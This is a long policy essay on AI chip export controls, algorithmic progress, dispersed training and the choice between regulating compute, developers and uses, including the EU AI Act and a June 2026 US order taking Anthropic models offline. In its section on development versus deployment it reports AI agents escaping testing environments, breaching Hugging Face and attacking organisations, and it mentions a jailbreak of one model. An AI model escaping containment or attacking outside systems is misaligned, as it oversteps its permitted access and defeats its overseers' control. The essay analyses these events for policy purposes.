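Renting chips to China is a better compromise than selling them, because an American cloud company can cut off a Chinese customer, while Nvidia can't take back an H200 in Shanghai. China would know this too, and might not want to depend on rented chips. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two policies, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation.

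### The AI OVERWATCH and MATCH Acts

Congress is close to tightening export controls. The text of the annual defence bill, released on 8 December 2026, includes the AI OVERWATCH, MATCH and Chip Security Acts, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the restrictions within days, but none of the three Acts is law yet.

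The AI OVERWATCH Act would stop Nvidia and its competitors from selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. These chips are a generation ahead of the H200, which BIS could still license case by case (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The Act would therefore mainly stop a president from extending the January policy to better chips. Its sponsor, the Republican senator Jim Banks, got it into the Senate's version of the defence bill in July (WBIW, 2026, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*).

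The MATCH Act concerns the machines that make chips. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) explains why some people want tighter rules on them. China already has several hundred older deep ultraviolet lithography machines, which manufacturers can use to make advanced chips, though less efficiently than with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. Current controls often name particular Chinese companies, so a machine may be legal to sell to one factory but not to another. Fedasiuk and Torres would ban sales to the whole country, define restricted machines by what they can do, and limit servicing of machines already there.

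A ban on a whole country is easier to enforce than a ban on specific factories, because officials don't have to work out which factory a machine is really for. But most of the machines are Dutch or Japanese, so the United States needs those countries to cooperate or has to threaten their companies. China has objected to all three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

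### Leaks and policy decisions

The US government allowed Chinese companies to get much of the American compute they have used. The H20 sales were legal, and so was renting chips in Malaysia. CSIS cited a projection that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, would lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity there by 2027, enough for about 500,000 H100s if AI chips filled all of it. The January rule could let Chinese companies buy almost a million H200s, according to an estimate cited by the Institute for Security and Technology. Those chips would provide more computing power than smugglers supplied in two years, according to Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling.

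Only the smuggled chips are evidence about whether a government can enforce a rule through the supply chain. The rest reflects the government's changing aims, and counting it as leakage too would make chip controls look nearly useless.

The response to the November rule is better evidence about enforcement. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the new list. Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they couldn't deliver servers already on order, and banks paused loans for related projects. This all happened within about three weeks, before the 90-day period ended. A few suppliers can evidently cut off a whole region quickly when they believe the government is serious. In this case, they also cut off honest customers.

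The Megaspeed case illustrates the risk of regulatory capture when there are so few suppliers. If the reports are accurate, Commerce paused an investigation into a chip supplier's customer after hearing from the supplier's lawyer.

The controls' success is also hard to judge because successive administrations haven't agreed on what they are for. The Institute for Security and Technology asks whether the aim is to cap China's abilities, to slow its progress, or only to influence how it develops. If the aim is a cap, hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips are a serious failure. If it is delay, the controls have probably contributed to a lag of some months. If it is to keep China dependent on American technology, some of the refusals were a mistake. The list of protected technologies has also grown to include biotechnology and green energy, according to the Asia Society, so the same enforcement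 agency has more to do.

These reversals would be a problem for the later stages of the staged approach, since companies won't spend much on complying with a limit that may disappear in six months. They matter less for record-keeping. Rhodium Group concludes that the US would have to stop smuggling and unregulated remote access whether it charges China for access to compute or denies it, because neither policy works while Chinese companies can get the same chips another way. Supporters of either policy therefore need to know where the chips are and who is renting them.

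## What could weaken control through chips

Chip rules work as long as AI developers need many AI chips and can get them from only a few companies. But better algorithms could reduce the number of chips a model needs. Developers could spread training across sites too small for anyone to monitor, or train on ordinary phones and computers. China could also build its own chip supply chain.

### Better algorithms

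Developers need less compute each year to train a model of a given ability, because they find better training methods and prepare better data. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, a model from 2020, but does much better on a standard test of general knowledge. That comparison implies that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of two to five each year.

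*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example of what would happen if the computing power needed to train a given model fell threefold each year. A model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. The cost falls even faster because chips also get cheaper.

Estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates, including a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, all of roughly three or four times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten times a year, counting all stages of training, with an 80% chance that the rate is between two and fifty. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests the rate might be 60 times a year, based on how quickly the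 least compute needed to reach each level of ability fell.

If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, a tenfold reduction takes log 10 ÷ log r years. The table shows how many years it would take until a developer could match a 10²⁶ FLOP run with 10²⁵ FLOP, and with 10²³ FLOP.

| Estimate | Yearly reduction | 10²⁵ is enough after | 10²³ is enough after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, low end | 2× | 3.3 years | 10 years |
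| Three similar estimates | About 3–4× | 1.7–2.2 years | 5–6.6 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 1 year | 3 years |
| Epoch AI, high end | 50× | 7 months | 1.8 years |
| MIRI | 60× | 7 months | 1.7 years |

These numbers are shaky because developers often don't disclose their training compute, and some train their models to do well on the tests that researchers use for comparison. Epoch AI's author accepts that one of his earlier papers may have overstated the rate by up to nine times. He still thinks "several times per year" is right, because different methods keep producing similar estimates.

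The best reply to worries about algorithmic efficiency is that much of the progress may itself depend on compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that trend continued up to 10²³, it would be more than 20,000 times as efficient. So a developer with a big cluster gains far more from the same invention than one with a small cluster, and some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas comes from developers using more chips.

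Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that with only 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency doubled about every 13 months instead of every 8, and almost all of that gain came from the switch to transformers. But the largest experiments behind these results used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of 10²³, so the extrapolation to that scale deserves little weight. Epoch AI also points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, probably mostly because of better data.

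In the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), researchers need compute for experiments as well as for training, so a limit on chips would slow algorithmic progress too. If compute growth halves, the length of the tasks that AI can complete also grows half as fast. But the model assumes that AI can't speed up its own development through software alone, which many people expect it to do.

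In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. That could mean algorithms are improving much faster. In a forum post, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then did so and applied two years of accumulated research at the same time. Loss falls when a developer uses more chips and also when it uses them better, so the loss figures alone aren't enough to tell which happened.

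OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested that AI companies agree not to go below a certain loss until they can monitor their models well enough. Better algorithms wouldn't weaken this limit as they weaken a compute threshold, because it applies to the result rather than the number of operations. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of ability, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Companies under a loss limit would therefore put more effort into reinforcement learning. Inspectors would also have to rely on the developer to measure its model's loss, whereas they can count chips without its help.

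### Training across many small sites

In dispersed training, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, and the sites then combine their results. They don't have to exchange results after every step the way chips in a single data centre do.

A site with 16 H100s can train a model with up to about 80 billion parameters, because the chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory and training typically takes around 16 bytes per parameter. One full set of updates for a model that size, at two bytes per parameter, is 160 gigabytes, which takes 21 minutes to send over a connection of one gigabit a second. Sites training such a model together would spend nearly all their time waiting if they exchanged updates after every ten-second step. If they exchange updates every 500 steps, they train for 83 minutes and then wait for 21, and compressing the updates would shorten the wait.

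Sixteen H100s is also the most that anyone could keep outside a monitored facility under Scher and colleagues' treaty. Five sites with sixteen chips each, running at 40% utilisation, could together reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. Reaching 10²⁶ in a year would take 500 sites and a total of 8,000 chips, which would cost about $250 million. Smugglers have moved far more chips than that, so a government with the money could probably get them.

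Astral Codex Ten reported in July 2026 that the largest successful dispersed training run had reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and that it used AI chips in different places, not home computers. If a frontier run takes 10²⁷ FLOP, 0.1% of it is 10²⁴ FLOP, which would be far too small to compete with the leading developers but already large enough to break the treaty.

How quickly the gap closes depends on uncertain growth rates. If dispersed runs grew tenfold a year while frontier runs grew fourfold, dispersed runs would reach the size of today's frontier runs in three years and catch up with the frontier in about seven and a half. If algorithms also improved tenfold a year, dispersed runs could match today's frontier models in a year and a half.

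Governments could respond by capping the memory in an unmonitored cluster, which would limit the size of the model it could train without splitting the model between sites. They could also lower the number of chips allowed in such a cluster, though inspectors would then have to deal with many more owners. Internet providers could look for regular bursts of traffic between sites, and intelligence agencies could look for the people involved. A competent group could disguise its traffic, but it would still have to buy thousands of chips, and a chip registry might reveal the pattern of purchases.

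Large companies also train across several sites, but they do so because one site may not have enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, an older forecast, estimated that a network of American data centres could support training runs of 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP by the end of the decade. Such networks pose little threat to control through chips, because each site would be enormous and easy to find. But a rule should count the total compute used for a model across all sites.

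### Phones, computers and gaming cards

According to Scott Alexander at Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. Alexander concludes that nobody, not even the Chinese government, could do this in secret.

The estimate looks reasonable for today's models. If there are about 8 billion phones and computers, 5–10% of them is 400–800 million. Each of these devices would have to contribute 50–100 billion operations a second to match 100,000 H100s running at 40% utilisation. Recent smartphones can in theory perform more than a trillion, so the estimate allows for more than 90% of that capacity being wasted. If anything, it overstates what phones could contribute, because they have too little memory for a large model, their connections are slow, and their owners often unplug them.

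The AI Futures Project sees a risk if an economic boom greatly increases production of consumer hardware. If production were on track to reach about twice current levels, the project would want governments to cap sales with tradable permits or make manufacturers redesign their chips so that they couldn't train AI. At current growth rates, production wouldn't reach that level until the mid-2030s.

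However, algorithms are improving faster than hardware. Epoch AI's best guess is that they become twice as efficient in less than four months, which helps someone with a network of phones as much as doubling the number of phones would. At that rate, if training a 2026 frontier model took 5–10% of the world's devices today, it would take 0.05–0.1%, or 4–8 million devices, two years later. Criminals have secretly controlled networks of millions of hijacked computers before.

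Plan A's defenders can reply that it would also slow algorithmic progress, because companies that had to publish their research would have less reason to look for improvements they couldn't keep to themselves. But anyone with hidden hardware could read that research too.

Gaming cards are a more immediate problem than phones. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* points out that some gaming cards suit AI work and are largely exempt from export controls. They are slower than data-centre chips and have less memory, but a buyer can put thousands of them in one building. A government could require a record of bulk orders without asking who owns each gaming computer, but someone could still buy the cards a few at a time.

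### China's own chips

Good figures on Chinese AI chip production are scarce. Longterm Wiki, a weak source that is now out of date, reports plans to make more than 600,000 chips in 2025. It also reports that low yields (only 20–50% of chips worked) and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory were holding production back.

Memory may be the tighter limit. The 7 million memory stacks that Samsung shipped to China in December 2024 would supply 875,000 processors with eight stacks each, if all of them went into AI chips. Once China uses up its stockpile, it will have to smuggle memory or make its own. Chinese factories also depend on foreign lithography machines and on foreign engineers to service them, which is why the MATCH Act would restrict both.

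Chinese spending is less of an obstacle to control through chips. China reportedly plans to spend $295 billion on data centres. The biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). Even if China spent its whole budget in one year, it would spend less than half as much.

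China might also struggle to spend the $295 billion. Half of it would buy about 5 million chips at $30,000 each. At 600,000 a year, Chinese factories would need eight years to make them. Production will surely grow, but for the next few years the plan probably depends on either much better yields or a lot of imports.

The United States can't withhold AI chips that China makes for itself. Chinese production matters less for an agreement between the two countries, because China's advanced chips also come from a handful of factories, and the Chinese government could register those chips as easily as the American government could register Nvidia's. The difficulty would be convincing the other side that the register was complete.

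### "The Closing Window"

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) brings these threats together. Barnett works at MIRI, which wants an international halt to frontier AI development. In August he asked whether governments could still impose a halt if they later decided they wanted one, and he concluded that they could lose the ability without noticing.

He lists 15 ways this could happen and judges how reversible each would be. These are the ones that bear most directly on chips:

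| Development | Could governments reverse it? | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms keep improving | Almost impossible | Lower compute limits, restrict research |
| A new approach needs far less compute | Almost impossible | Restrict research |
| Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible | Monitor inference |
| Dispersed training works at scale | Difficult | Limit memory and cluster size |
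| Too many existing chips are untraceable | Difficult | Find stockpiles, fight smuggling |
| New chips come from too many factories | Difficult | Control exports of chipmaking machines |
| Countries learn to fool the monitoring equipment | Yes | Full access for inspectors, or switch chips off |

These threats make one another worse. Hidden chips are more dangerous when algorithms are efficient, and dispersed training is more useful to someone who has hidden chips. The worst development would be the creation of a dangerous model, because the model could run on a few chips and its developer couldn't prove to a rival country that it had deleted every copy. Governments would then have to monitor inference on clusters small enough to fit in an office.

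Barnett concedes that nobody knows how many untraceable chips are too many, or which model would be the first dangerous one, and concludes that governments should act early. That is sensible for inexpensive measures, but it is a poor guide to when to stop adding restrictions, since the same uncertainty could justify almost any of them. People who think catastrophe is much less likely than MIRI does will want to stop sooner.

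Most of his recommendations belong to the early part of the staged approach: find existing chips, put tamper-resistant location checks in new ones, make developers report their models' abilities, and pay for research on monitoring. He also wants governments to keep the supply chain concentrated by letting chipmaking machines go only to countries likely to accept inspections later, and by encouraging small buyers to rent chips from large cloud companies instead of owning them.

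He acknowledges that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well as take these measures. Inspectors would find research much harder to check than a data centre, but few people can advance the frontier, and other countries might notice if the best of them disappeared into a secret project. Watching researchers won't help much once AI systems can do the research themselves.

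The evidence that compute requirements will collapse suddenly is weaker than the evidence that they will fall gradually. According to one reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, breakthroughs that work with far less than frontier compute have been rare. They could become more common if AI does most of the searching for them, but a policy designed for a gradual decline would still be defensible.

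### The price of a concentrated supply chain

Keeping the supply chain concentrated, as advised, has drawbacks. AI Now Institute's *Computational Power and AI* (2023) describes the supply of computing power as "profoundly monopolized at key points" and argues that this concentration affects who gets computing power. If governments steer small buyers towards renting, they will mostly send them to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, some of which also compete with those buyers.

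The concentration of chipmaking in Taiwan is a separate danger, because a war or blockade there could stop most of the world's production of AI chips. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) also warns that China could try to plant hidden flaws in chips on their way to American data centres. Moving production to the United States would take years.

A few companies can dominate a supply chain without having all their plants in Taiwan. If TSMC builds more plants in Arizona, a regulator still deals with TSMC, and an earthquake in Taiwan does less harm. Barnett's advice allows for this, since he would restrict chipmaking machines according to whether a country is likely to cooperate. However, his approach would sacrifice competition. A second company as good as TSMC would probably make chips cheaper and shortages rarer, but it would also give regulators another packaging line to watch.

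Some argue that controls destroy the concentration they depend on by giving China a reason to build its own supply chain. Beijing's reluctance to approve H200 imports suggests that China would build one even without controls. The argument is also stronger for controls on chips than for controls on the machines that make them, because a factory that can't get modern lithography machines can't quickly replace imported chips, however much its government wants it to.

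By making chips scarce, controls may also push developers to find more efficient methods. The Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months while using less training compute, and it published many of its efficient methods. If efficiency gains mostly depend on having lots of compute, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests, controls slow them on balance, but controls could speed them up if the gains mostly depend on clever people with a strong incentive. The evidence is too thin to say with much confidence which is true.

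### The frontier and a fixed capability

A government may have two aims that are easy to confuse. One is to control the frontier, meaning the most capable models anyone can build at the time. The other is to keep a particular ability, such as designing a dangerous virus, away from people who would misuse it.

A rival chip supply chain at full scale would threaten control of the frontier much more than better algorithms, phones or smuggled chips do. So would a new approach to AI that gained little from extra compute. Better algorithms do little to weaken control because the developer with the biggest cluster can use them too and stay ahead of anyone with a small one. Phones and smuggled chips matter little unless one group can bring enough of them together. Tavenner describes the roughly 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 as equal to one or two of the best AI supercomputers, but they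 went to many separate buyers.

Better algorithms are the main problem for controlling a fixed capability through chips. Suppose an ability that governments want to contain takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. Once 10²³ is enough, 16 H100s could train it in about six months. At Epoch AI's best guess for the rate of algorithmic progress, that reduction would take three years, and at the low end of its range, ten. It would probably take longer than the average rate implies, because small clusters seem to benefit less from new methods. Running the model also gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that inference efficiency improves around threefold a year.

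Controlling frontier training would somewhat slow small developers, who often catch up by distilling larger models. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with about 3% of the training compute. Developers can't distill a model that nobody has trained. But once the larger model exists, and especially if someone publishes its weights, chip controls can only delay its spread.

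That delay can still be useful. If the largest developers find a dangerous ability three years before anyone could reproduce it on 16 chips, governments have three years to prepare vaccines or repair vulnerable software, provided someone tells them about it.

The two aims also require opposite changes to a compute threshold. If frontier runs grow fourfold a year, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP meant to catch only the largest would have to rise to 1.6 × 10²⁷ in two years. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, a threshold meant to catch every model with today's most dangerous abilities would have to fall to 10²⁴ over the same period. The second threshold would then be 1,600 times lower than the first and would apply to many developers who are nowhere near the frontier.

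## How this compares with regulating models, applications and users

A compute threshold low enough to catch every dangerous model would also catch many small developers, which is a reason to consider how much governments could do without going through chips. Governments could write rules for four groups. Compute suppliers make, sell and rent out AI chips. Model developers train AI models and decide who may use them. Deployers are the businesses and public bodies that put a model to work, such as a bank that uses one to assess loans. Users are the people who type in requests. Some companies belong to several groups. Google, for example, designs chips, rents them out, trains models and builds them into its own products.

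| | Compute suppliers | Model developers | Deployers | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of regulated parties | A few chipmakers, more cloud companies and resellers | Tens near the frontier | Possibly millions | Hundreds of millions at least |
| When a rule can act | Before and during training, or when someone rents chips to run a model | Before release, and afterwards if the developer hosts the model | When a business starts using AI for a task | Mostly after the harm |
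| What they know | Chips, hours, customers | Training data, test results, requests to hosted models | The purpose, the people affected, the results | Their own intentions |
| Harms they can best prevent | Those that need very large models or very many copies | Dangerous abilities, weak safeguards | Discrimination, bad advice, unsafe products | Fraud, hacking, harassment |
| Cost to harmless uses | Low for records, high for refusals | Low for testing, very high if a model goes offline | Limited to the regulated uses, but with a lot of paperwork | Low |
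| Ease of evasion | Hard with a big cluster, easy with a small one | Hard with a hosted model, easy once the weights are public | Fairly easy for a small business | Easy for someone anonymous or abroad |

The table is a rough guide, but it shows why no single target is best for everything. Chipmakers are few but know almost nothing about what people do with AI. Deployers know a great deal about this, but there are far too many of them to inspect. Developers are well informed and also few, with Sastry and colleagues counting only tens of organisations at the frontier. Much of the argument for regulating a few large firms applies to developers too, so supporters of chip rules have to explain what those rules add.

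### Development versus deployment

In most industries, the law focuses on how companies sell products and how people use them. For example, it keeps unsafe cars off the market and makes the manufacturer pay if the brakes fail. Sastry and colleagues expect any system for regulating frontier AI to include rules on deployment, although they think regulating every deployment would be neither feasible nor desirable. They argue that these rules can't prevent the worst harms unless governments also regulate development.

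Enforcement starts with chips partly because a regulator can't find every copy of a model. Running a copy takes few chips, and a hacker or an employee can steal the weights even if the developer keeps them secret. The thieves may be criminals or foreign governments, who don't worry much about fines. If 1,000 groups were running a stolen model and investigators found 99% of them, ten would still have it. That would be an excellent result for a model that writes misleading advertisements, but if the model can help design a pathogen, any of those ten groups could still use it to try.

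The damage can also spread far beyond the place where the model runs. A computer virus that someone designed on one rented server could infect machines whose owners have never used AI, and a regulator could miss this risk by concentrating, reasonably enough, on AI in power stations and on products with millions of users. Sastry and colleagues add that a model can be dangerous while only its developer is using it. The danger may be greater then, because the model may have access to the company's private code and its own weights.

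Two incidents in the summer of 2026 support this last point. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their testing environments. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. A rule that covered only customers' use of AI would have missed both incidents because they happened during testing.

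Chip records would have missed them too, because a cloud company would have seen a familiar customer using its usual number of chips. Only a rule about how developers contain and monitor their own experiments would have helped. Sastry and colleagues make a good case that governments need to regulate development, and they consider compute the most practical input to track for detecting and monitoring it. A government already knows about OpenAI, so the main monitoring uses of chip and cloud records are to find unknown developers and to check what known ones report.

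### The case for regulating use

Supporters of downstream rules point out that the same model can help or harm depending on who uses it and why. A request to find flaws in a program looks much the same whether it comes from a hospital's security team or someone planning to attack the hospital. A chatbot's guess at a drug dose is harmless in a novel but could kill a patient on a ward. The amount of compute used to train the model is the same in each case, so a rule based on training compute can't separate the harmful uses from the harmless ones.

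Governments also have many of the laws they need. Fraud is illegal whether or not a model wrote the email. An employer can't escape a discrimination claim by blaming its software, and a doctor who follows a chatbot's bad advice is still responsible for the patient. The agencies that enforce these laws already take complaints and know the industries they regulate. In January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into the social network X over sexually explicit images that people made with its AI tool, Grok. The Commission used the Digital Services Act, a law about online platforms (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026), and didn't need any information about X's chips to do so.

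Even much better chip tracking could not replace rules on how AI is used, because harmful uses can take the same amount of computing as harmless ones. A lender that rejects applicants from certain neighbourhoods uses no more computing than a fair one. Fraudulent emails take as many operations as honest emails of the same length, and a wrong diagnosis takes as many as a right one.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a more general reason to look downstream. They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think it will transform society no faster than people and organisations change. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, a policy that depends on keeping such models out of the wrong hands will eventually fail, and society needs other defences. They think the most neglected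 of these is resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

Kapoor and colleagues criticise some of the AI industry's fiercest opponents for assuming, as its chief executives do, that the models' abilities decide everything. People who believe this tend to focus on slowing AI down. Kapoor and colleagues accept that a slower pace can provide valuable time, but they also object to people who treat existing institutions as fixed. Their example is resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers.

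*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet. The comparison with electricity lends some support to regulating both chips and applications, since governments regulate power stations as well as appliances.

The downstream argument is very strong for harms that are common and repairable. Courts can compensate someone who unfairly lost a job, and regulators can learn from the case. The argument is weaker for deliberate attacks. A hospital that wants to adopt AI has to retrain its staff and satisfy its regulators, which slows it down, but a criminal gang ignores regulators. Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones, and success at breaking into a computer is very easy to verify.

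They could correctly reply that gangs have bottlenecks of their own, such as laundering the money, and that well-maintained software resists attackers whatever model they use. But the policy then depends on defenders repairing flaws about as quickly as attackers find them, and nobody yet knows whether defenders can.

### European rules on uses and models

The EU's AI Act regulates uses and models. It bans some uses. Since 2 December 2026, the ban has covered systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent. It classifies other uses as high-risk, including AI for hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and AI in products such as medical devices.

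Companies that supply a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works, log what it does and make human oversight possible. *Article 26*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires deployers to take steps to ensure that they follow the supplier's instructions. These duties depend on how a model is used rather than its size, so they apply to a bank that assesses loans with a tiny model but not to a novelist who writes with the most powerful one.

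Most of these duties have not started. They were due to apply from August 2026, but National Law Review reports that an amendment called the AI Omnibus moved them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Some simpler rules began in August 2026. Chatbots have to tell people that they are talking to a machine unless this is obvious, and deployers have to label deepfakes. Companies whose products generate text, images, audio or video must add marks that software can detect, although products already on the market had until December to comply.

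The Commission's powers over model developers, by contrast, took effect on time. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the Commission tied the proposed delay to technical standards and testing arrangements that weren't ready. A rule for banks and employers in 27 countries needs many more of these than a rule for a few dozen developers. This is some evidence that governments can bring rules into force more easily when few parties have to obey them, though this case involves developers rather than chip companies.

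The AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for these models, can increase pressure on a developer in steps:

- It can demand documents, such as test results and summaries of training data.
- It can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can require access to the source code.
- It can tell the developer to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, to restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it.

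A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding in return for ending the case. Developers have a reason to cooperate because the Commission can itself fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, that would be more than €9 billion by Christoph's estimate. Enforcement of the EU's data protection law is slower partly because the EU divides it among 27 national authorities, some of them short of staff.

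The AI Office is short of staff too. Christoph describes its unit for the riskiest models as small, and cites a recommendation to have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office plans to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if these don't settle its concerns, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

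The escaped agents are the first real test of these powers. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October and was still assessing their replies in early December. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. The Act exempts research, and lawyers dispute whether it covers incidents during internal tests, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks. If the sceptical lawyers are right, the Act does not cover incidents during internal testing, one of the stages that worries Sastry and colleagues most.

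### The June 2026 shutdown

The United States has no comparable law, so in June 2026 its government improvised by using export controls to take two AI models offline. Until then, export controls had mainly been a tool for regulating chips and the machines that make them.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few cybersecurity partners |
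| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence to give any foreigner access; Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 23 June | Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sues the government |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts certain trusted partners from the rule on Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public |

Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, writes that Amazon's chief executive passed the findings to the Treasury Secretary, and that the government issued its order after a 24-hour scramble. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no details of the security concern. The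 order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check every user's nationality immediately, so it cut off access for Americans as well.

The letter was of the "is-informed" type, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. This letter was far broader because it required a licence for every foreigner in the world. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies its two legal grounds. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.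 The other is a regulation on goods that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these grounds to impose such a broad requirement.

It is also doubtful that letting someone use a model is an export. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it "a considerable stretch" to call this a release of the technology. Commerce could argue that a foreign company might copy the model's abilities through distillation. But the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude finished programs, even though a skilled programmer can often work out how one was written. The pending Remote Access Security Act also suggests that some members of Congress think export law doesn't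 yet cover remote access.

Legion dropped its lawsuit once access returned, so no court settled the question. A future administration could send another company a similar letter and restart the argument.

Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to several security commitments. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company promises to give the government early access to its most advanced models, tell it quickly about serious jailbreaks and supply computing power for government tests. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it wrongly blocks more ordinary programming requests than before.

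The shutdown may have improved security very little. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same software flaws. In the one case where Fable 5 had shown how to exploit a flaw, every model the company tried could do the same, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Anthropic has an interest in making the jailbreak look minor, and the government hasn't published its own evidence. But if the company is right, Commerce took a product away from hundreds of millions of people while attackers could get the same help elsewhere.

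Politics makes the decision harder to judge. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, after the company sought limits on how the military used its models. Rasser argues that even good evidence needs a proper process, and that without one the government can act on one company's unchecked claims about a competitor. His argument doesn't depend on the theory that the order was retaliation. He would create an AI security agency by law, with emergency powers short of a complete shutdown. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process.

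Even so, the order, a single letter, led Anthropic to withdraw a model worldwide within hours, while a ban on chip sales would have left the company's existing chips running. A government with good evidence and a remedy that fits can get quick obedience from a large, law-abiding developer that hosts its own models without using the chip supply chain. The Commission's enquiry, by contrast, has been slow. Five months after OpenAI's disclosure, it hadn't got past asking for information.

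### American bills on frontier developers

Three proposals in Congress would replace ad hoc measures with a permanent system of rules that apply mainly to developers. Each would set up a regulator inside the Commerce Department with the power to have frontier models evaluated and to block dangerous ones, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None would override stronger state laws, and none had passed by early December.

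Federal proposals to regulate AI models differ in how much they would require. The FRONTIER Act, from Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan, contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models unintentionally harm other people. It would also let the government limit how fast AI abilities grow, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

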